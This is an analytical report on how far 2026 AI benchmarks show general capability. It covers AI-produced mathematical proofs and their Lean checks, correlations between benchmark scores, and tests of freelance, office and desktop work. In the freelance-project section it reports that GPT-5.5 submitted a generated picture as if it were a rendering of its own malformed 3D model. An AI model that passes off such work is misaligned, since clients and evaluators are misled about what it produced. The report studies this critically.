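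A low score on this benchmark may understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model must also translate its argument into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit-distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library.

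The 3% is also the result for only one model at one budget, and later results soon exceeded it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month.

### What company announcements leave out

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao said that most evidence about AI and open problems had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list four shortcomings of this evidence that Tao described in his lecture and add a fifth, the lack of comparison between models.

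- Reporting bias: companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- Hidden costs: they often do not disclose the number of attempts or the computing power used.
- Human help: mathematicians may have steered the model through prompts that nobody has published.
- Contamination: part of the solution may already have been in the literature.
- Comparison: different models have not tried the same problems, so nobody knows which is best or when the ability first appeared.

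A controlled benchmark avoids all of these issues except contamination. It sets the list of problems, the budget and the software in advance, allows no human guidance, and reports every result for every model. Using open problems prevents the most obvious form of contamination, in which a model repeats a published solution. But it does not show how many of the ideas in a solution are new, which experts may need a long time to judge.

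Several announcements in 2026 had these gaps. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, gave solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main question. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

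The proof that made headlines concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a breakdown is possible, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

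According to OpenAI, the group of about 10,000 AI agents that found the proof did so 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than Astra. Staff gave separate groups different versions of the question and moved agents from other problems after the model had solved a related one. They also used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The work produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated would cost about $22 million at retail prices, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

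That is more than 70,000 times the budget for one problem in FrontierMath Erdős. The result shows what a huge, guided effort could achieve, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would solve a difficult problem it was simply given.

The proof also built on human work. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a related set of equations breaks down under a less smooth force, using techniques developed in Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral thesis. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the unpublished work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were studying similar questions. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

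### The 372 problems and the missing denominator

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. This time, human help and extreme spending can't explain most of the results. Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and averaged about three hours of computing per solution.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, of the 372 problems, 63% have a claimed full solution, another 27% have a claimed solution to a special case, and 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The success rate depends on whether one counts full solutions, special cases or complete Lean proofs.

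| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Hindustan Times (2026) gives an earlier count of 127 problems with Lean code, which would lower the last figure to 3.2%.

Readers could not work out the success rate from the list of successes without knowing that the model tried 4,000 problems. A model that tried only 400 could have produced the same 372 results with a success rate of 93%. Counting the failed attempts also raises the computing time per solution. If they used as much computing as the successful ones, the average was about 32 hours per solution (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372).

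The total doesn't show which problems the model failed to solve, and OpenAI has not said. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs of 90 problems from an AI-made list of the 500 most important in mathematics. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model solved 18% of them and about 8% of the rest. That would suggest the model does better on famous problems than on obscure ones, perhaps because mathematicians have written more about them. But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model was given all 500.

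By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Mowshowitz, the three withdrawn proofs had no Lean version. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. However, finding few errors in the first four days is only weak evidence that the proofs are correct, because many of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

### What a Lean check establishes

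When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the software has a bug. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet checked this for the October results.

A Lean check also does not show that an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof of this, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. Asked to write the same argument in Lean, Astra instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who knew only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument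 was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds how sharply a certain function can vary, assuming bounds on four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function. The corresponding Lean step assumes bounds on five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument.

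Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the code really solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean code is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but the argument in the paper still needs ordinary review. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their own, stronger Navier–Stokes result. No independent check of it seems to be public yet.

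Outsiders have checked some of the October results more thoroughly than others. The best supported is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that earlier methods could not exclude. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. An outside programmer has repeated the Lean check, and human experts have worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). By contrast, the release's claim about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

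### The claims of late October and November

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes one as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture about waves. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which the Hindustan Times mentions. Another result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems have no fast algorithm. OpenAI published both manuscripts and asked the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to help examine the disproof. Neither result seems to have independent confirmation yet.

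The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

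It is disputed whether this solves half of the Millennium problem. The official description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes this description and argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. If so, the formal theorem may be correct and still not meet the prize's conditions. The committee released the manuscript later in November. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the same blog, calls the assessments of OpenAI's broader claims about particle physics highly incomplete.

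Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, has been checked much more thoroughly. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for prime numbers lie on one line. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, named after Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day.

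Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis, and that the proof added no unproven assumptions. Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error. The Clay Institute will not consider a prize until at least two years after publication, and it also requires that mathematicians generally accept the proof.

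This is strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it does not show that Claude could have proved it alone. Alpöge says he guided the search towards a combination of two ideas, though PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math’s Most Infamous Unsolved Problem* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The announcement also does not show how often similar collaborations fail. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

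### General models and checkable proofs

The systems behind these results seem more general than the narrow solvers that did well on ARC's grid puzzles. Claude and Astra are commercial models that people use for many kinds of work. OpenAI says its internal model has set records on its benchmarks "including mathematics", which suggests it is a general model too. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model on other tasks, and neither company has disclosed how much of its training went into mathematics.

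A general model can still have uneven abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was strong at mathematics but played ARC-AGI-3's games poorly. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The October release covers a wide range of mathematics, from number theory to quantum computing, but nearly all of it consists of precisely stated questions with provable answers.

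Math problems whose proofs a program can check are unusually convenient for training. A model can write many proofs, a program can reject the invalid ones, and developers can train the model to produce more like the valid ones. This cycle needs no human judge, so a company can repeat it on a scale that would be impossible for legal advice or lesson plans.

A checker also helps when the model is in use. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a proof independently has a 3% chance of success. A hundred attempts would include at least one valid proof about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97^100), and the checker would identify it. Without a checker, the user would have a hundred plausible documents and no easy way to choose between them. Epoch's 172 failed attempts show that repetition often isn't enough, because some problems are too hard for the model.

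Some evidence suggests that models can find a proof without Lean. OpenAI's agents completed the Navier–Stokes argument before Astra translated it into Lean, which took another 17 hours. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the company dates its written Yang–Mills proof to 9 September and the Lean version to 16 October. More than half of the October problems still had no complete Lean proof. The models must therefore have some ability to judge long arguments without a formal checker, although they may have acquired it by training on problems whose answers a program could check.

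Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the AI industry as committing huge resources to the idea that automating proof will lead to a more general ability to reason. The proofs of 2026 are evidence that automating proof is working. Solving open problems is also much better evidence of original mathematical work than a high FrontierMath score. But every success is itself a proof, so these results do not test whether the ability extends to more general reasoning or other kinds of work.

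Some of the successes may also reflect persistence more than new ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a very complicated programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off. Finishing a programme like Balaban's is a rare and valuable ability, but it differs from inventing an approach where none exists.

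### Mathematicians' objection to the benchmark

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". More than 8,000 colleagues later signed it. According to the Hindustan Times, they object to using open problems to test new models because companies risk closing lines of research too early, without producing the techniques, questions and understanding that mathematicians hope to gain from working on these problems.

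The Riemann proof illustrates the worry. In March 2026, Tao had told an interviewer that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof may well contain one, but nobody can tell yet. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

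However, mathematicians can come to understand a result later. Bloom has already rewritten Astra's answer to Erdős's problem 1 in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural, and OpenAI says its unit-distance result has inspired further research. The company formed an advisory group of nine mathematicians before the October release and promised to fund conferences on the results. But it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems, which makes the experts' work harder.

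The objection is mainly about what is good for mathematics, and a model's proof is still valid if it closes a line of research. But the objection also bears on what the results measure, because a benchmark of open problems gives credit for settling a question but not for explaining the answer or asking a better question. Adamczewski and Bloom, whose own benchmark is open to the same objection, acknowledge this limit. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out how to state the crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them.

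## Whether scores on different benchmarks share a common factor

Tests of grid puzzles, bug fixes and proofs each cover one kind of work, so a high score on one is not direct evidence of ability on the others. Defenders of narrow tests argue that such a test can still indicate general capability if models that do well on it usually do well on very different tests too.

Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single underlying quantity, called a common factor, statistically accounts for much of the variation between people. Chollet's argument from human test results relied on this pattern.

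Researchers have since found a similar pattern in AI models. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found that the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. (Epoch's notes on its method swap these two figures, presumably by mistake.) Some pairs had only five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough estimates.

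### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses this agreement to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one ability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

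- C is the model's ability, which is its ECI value.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point.

A model's expected score rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The table shows the calculation for GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests writing machine-learning programs for unusual data.

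| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (α) | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Ability minus difficulty (150 − 145.4) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Slope × difference | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Expected score for GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI-1's steep slope makes it good at separating models of similar ability, but only over a short stretch of the scale.

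Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, but not ARC-AGI-3. Epoch also corrects for known errors. For example, it rescales scores on the first version of FrontierMath so that a model can reach 100% without matching the benchmark's wrong answers.

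The formula would give every model a number even if no common factor existed, so the evidence for one is how well that number predicts scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. This is a good fit, but the researchers had used the same scores to estimate the curves.

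They also tested how well the index predicts an outside measure, METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models can complete half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Ability values accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model, even though METR's tasks are also mostly software. So even if a common factor exists, a single narrow test can measure it poorly.

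### What remains after the first component

Principal component analysis is another way to look for a common factor. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that does the same for the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component captures about half of the variation.

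The largest weights in this component are all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the largest, 0.30, followed by FrontierMath's first three tiers at 0.25, SWE-bench Verified at 0.23 and FrontierMath Tier 4 at 0.19. Coding and mathematics tests therefore both reflect the common component. The analysis covered only benchmarks created since 2023, so it presumably left out ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019. Epoch also estimated models' missing scores from the scores of similar models, which may have made the shared pattern look stronger than it is.

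The second component is much smaller, and Epoch could barely distinguish it from what random data would produce. It weights tests of computer use and office tasks positively, and vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4 negatively. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest.

Ho and colleagues found a similar split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's models did better.

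Epoch now also calculates separate values for mathematics and software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's ability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models are still stronger at software than expected from their general values. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics values of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general values.

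Among the 19 models from the second half of 2026 that ARC Prize lists with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.89. However, some models with nearly equal ARC-AGI-2 scores had very different scores on ARC-AGI-3's games, and differences in harness may have distorted the correlation. ARC-AGI-2 scores are therefore a good guide to how a varied group of models will rank on the games, but not to how well a particular model will play.

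### Factor analyses of language models

Academic researchers have also found a strong common factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed tests of reasoning, knowledge, language and mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of scores collected by Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers five well-known tests, including two mathematics sets and one coding test.

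| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the methods differ and the result depends heavily on how similar the tests are. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k of the variation. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.73 would give (1 + 9 × 0.73) ÷ 10, or about 76%. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how strongly the chosen tests correlate, not why they do.

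In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation, less than in any of these studies. This does not mean that AI models have a more general kind of intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think their figure may be too high because their tests were too similar, and they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence". They would expect general intelligence to show up on both verbal and spatial tests. The 2026 analysis of 156 models treats its strong factor partly as a fault in current testing, because the factor suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

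### The effect of scale and release date

The correlations may arise simply because newer models usually use more computing power and developers train them on coding, mathematics and many other skills at once. Scores on unrelated skills would then rise together, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age.

Epoch AI acknowledges that release date and computing power affect its correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Even a few months make a large difference. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, a difference of 13 ECI points, in about eleven months.

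Release date alone could produce a correlation as high as Epoch's. Suppose two skills are unrelated except that developers improve both every year, and each score correlates at 0.85 (an invented figure) with release date. The two scores would then correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

Comparing models released close together reduces this effect. OpenAI published scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 for five leading models released between June and September 2026. The rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.15, which is what one would expect if much of the usual agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. But five models are far too few for a reliable figure, and three of them are within about a point of each other on ARC-AGI-2. For the same five models, the correlation between FrontierMath and a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is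 about 0.6.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities govern performance, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

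In a deep world, a gain on ARC-AGI would itself be a sign of better performance elsewhere, while in a contingent world it would be a sign only if the developer had also worked on those other skills. Epoch takes the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers the heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence, but training on such data might also improve other skills.

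Epoch suggests that a better test would be to see whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the common factor. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a benchmark at its launch in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. But those scores fit both explanations. The ECI formula predicts scores near zero for all models on any benchmark whose difficulty is far above their ability, and scores that hardly vary cannot show whether a benchmark follows the common factor. By the time scores had spread out, developers had been able to train on the format for months.

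### When the correlation fails

For ordinary commercial models, a narrow test can be a useful signal of broader ability, even if scores on different benchmarks rise together only because developers improve many skills at once. As long as developers keep doing this, a model that does much better on ARC-AGI-2 than its predecessor will probably do better on other tests too. That inference no longer holds when someone works on improving performance on that test alone.

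An ability estimate based on ARC-AGI-1 alone can badly overstate how general a system is. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle network, scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If we use the formula in reverse to estimate ability from that score, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, we get about 142. Epoch gives o1, a general language model from OpenAI, a similar ability of 142.7, but the puzzle network can't read a sentence.

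Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an overall capability value. This keeps it from judging a model's general capability by a single benchmark, as someone who looks only at an ARC-AGI score could do. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

The way researchers choose their data also makes the correlation look more dependable than it is. Ho and colleagues concentrated on widely cited models and avoided those that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark. This was sensible for an index of general models, which such systems would have distorted, but it largely excluded the systems for which the correlation is most likely to fail. The results therefore support the claim that general models with high scores on one test tend to have high scores on others, but not that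 any system with a high score is general.

Tuning a general model for particular benchmarks is harder to detect. Epoch notes that developers can do this, which would make the index overestimate their models. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do it more aggressively. If developers tuned their models for ARC-AGI in particular, scores on it would rise faster than scores on other tests, and past correlations would be less reliable for predicting how new models perform.

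### A factor across models and the abilities of one model

Even a common factor that reflected a real shared cause would not be the same thing as general intelligence in a model, because factor analysis describes differences between models. Newer cars tend to have better brakes, engines and radios than older ones, so a statistician could find a strong "car quality" factor. That factor would not correspond to any part of a car, and a car could rank high on it while lacking abilities that all cars lack, such as flight.

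An ability that every model lacks does not affect the common factor. Suppose that 20 models vary widely on ten tests and all score zero on an eleventh. Scores on the eleventh test don't vary, so adding it doesn't change the common factor among the other ten. Leading models all scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, although they differed on many other benchmarks.

Correlations also don't measure how good models are at each task in absolute terms, which can vary widely. METR originally estimated time horizons for software and research tasks, where they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, such as science questions, contest mathematics and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for computer use were up to about 100 times shorter than those for software. The best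 models at the time had a software horizon of about an hour and a half, so a horizon 100 times shorter would be less than a minute.

Models have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of this skill, though a percentage on that test cannot be compared directly with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it has kept updating in 2026, reports that horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends but at different levels. METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Similar trends would produce high correlations between fields even if models were excellent in one and nearly useless in another.

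### Two models that swap places

If each model's ability were a single number, the more able model would do better on every benchmark, apart from chance and differences in set-up. In the ECI formula, a higher ability always gives a higher expected score. Astra and Claude Opus 5 do not fit this pattern.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 30.16% |
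| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 63.1 |

Astra scored more than twice as high as Opus 5 in ARC Prize's tests on the games, but Opus 5 leads by 6.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects. The exam has well over 2,000 questions, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, though the tools each model used may account for part of it. The exam scores come from OpenAI's results table, and OpenAI had no reason to make its model look worse than a rival's.

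GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also rank in a different order on each benchmark. Sol leads on FrontierMath Tier 4, by 83.0% to 73.2%, but trails on ARC-AGI-3, by 7.8% to 30.2%. This example is weaker because the gap on FrontierMath is only four problems out of 41, and the harness lowered Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Reversals like these can occur even when benchmarks share a strong common factor. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a rank correlation of 0.73, the tests will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. Reversals should be more common between two leading models released within months of each other, because their general abilities are much closer than those of a random pair. An ARC-AGI score can therefore help distinguish a strong general model from a weak one, but it is a poor way to choose between two of the best.

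## How leading models do on work without an automatic check

Giving the same models varied work and having people judge the results is a more direct check than comparing benchmarks. If high scores on puzzles, bug fixes and mathematics problems show general capability, models with those scores should also produce work that a client or employer would accept.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

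*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on projects that clients had already paid for on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers supplied the projects, and the developers kept 240 of the initial 550 after checking that they were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. In one project, the AI receives photographs of earbuds and has to produce a 3D model and five animations of their features.

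Three trained evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best system passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 also scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and reportedly 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

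Better test conditions account for some of the rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. Agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran under these newer conditions, and Opus 4.8 passed about 20 projects while Fable 5 passed about 38. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but mainly to cover its higher prices, so most of the difference probably comes from the model.

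A fair target for the automation rate is well below 100%, because a second freelancer would also fail to match the first on some projects. Similarly, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches. Even so, 15.8% is probably far below what a competent freelancer would score.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to agree with people about older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and submitted a picture from an image generator as a rendering of it. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which is the kind of task today's agents do badly.

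The index excludes projects that need conversation with the client, physical labour or months of waiting for results, and it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham add that evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking or listening. The projects are therefore mostly multimedia work, where AI models are generally weaker than with text, and the low scores partly reflect this choice of projects.

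### Office tasks from 44 occupations

Models do much better on GDPval, a test of mostly written work. The test, which OpenAI introduced in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Of the 1,320 tasks, 220 are public. One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

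Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported a top score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each score 57%, because each would win half of the remaining comparisons. By this measure, the experts already preferred the model's work to the professionals'.

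How well GPT-5.2 does real work therefore depends heavily on the test. It won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but passed 2.5% of the freelance projects at a medium setting. The reasoning setting might explain a little of this gap, but the tasks differ much more than the settings do. GDPval tasks take people about seven hours on average and usually end in a document or spreadsheet.

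A GDPval task is also more clearly defined than most office work. The model can get everything it needs from the prompt, the attached files and, in some cases, web searches, and it submits one answer without asking questions or receiving feedback. In a real office, people often have to work out what the task is and which of the company's files and policies matter. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks require an outlook for a period that has since passed, so a model with web access may be able to look up what happened. They conclude that high scores would show that people can delegate isolated tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking, but not that AI can take over whole jobs.

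More recent GDPval results mostly compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has AI judges choose between two models' answers to the public tasks and converts the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. These ratings don't measure how often a model would beat a professional. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are effectively tied, since each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. The reference model has 1600 points, and on the usual Elo formula Opus 5.5 would beat it about 82% of the time.

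### Long tasks on a computer desktop

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can use a computer to carry out long professional tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 108 tasks, with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours. The designers looked for tasks that combine several applications, specialised software and realistic files, so the tasks are not a random sample of office work.

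A program checks this test automatically by inspecting the computer's final state. The test is still useful here because its tasks are more varied than software repair and, unlike GDPval's, some require the agent to ask a user, played by an AI model, for information or permission. The websites are imitations, and the check can't cover everything a colleague would notice about the result.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI reports much higher figures, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but these are probably partial scores, which give credit for the parts of a task that an agent got right. An agent that meets seven of ten requirements on every task has a partial score of 70% but fully completes none of them. If an agent had a 72.6% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, independently of the others, it would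 fully complete only about 4% of the tasks (0.726^10). Real successes tend to cluster in the easier tasks, so a real agent with that partial score would complete more, but we can't calculate how many from the partial score alone.

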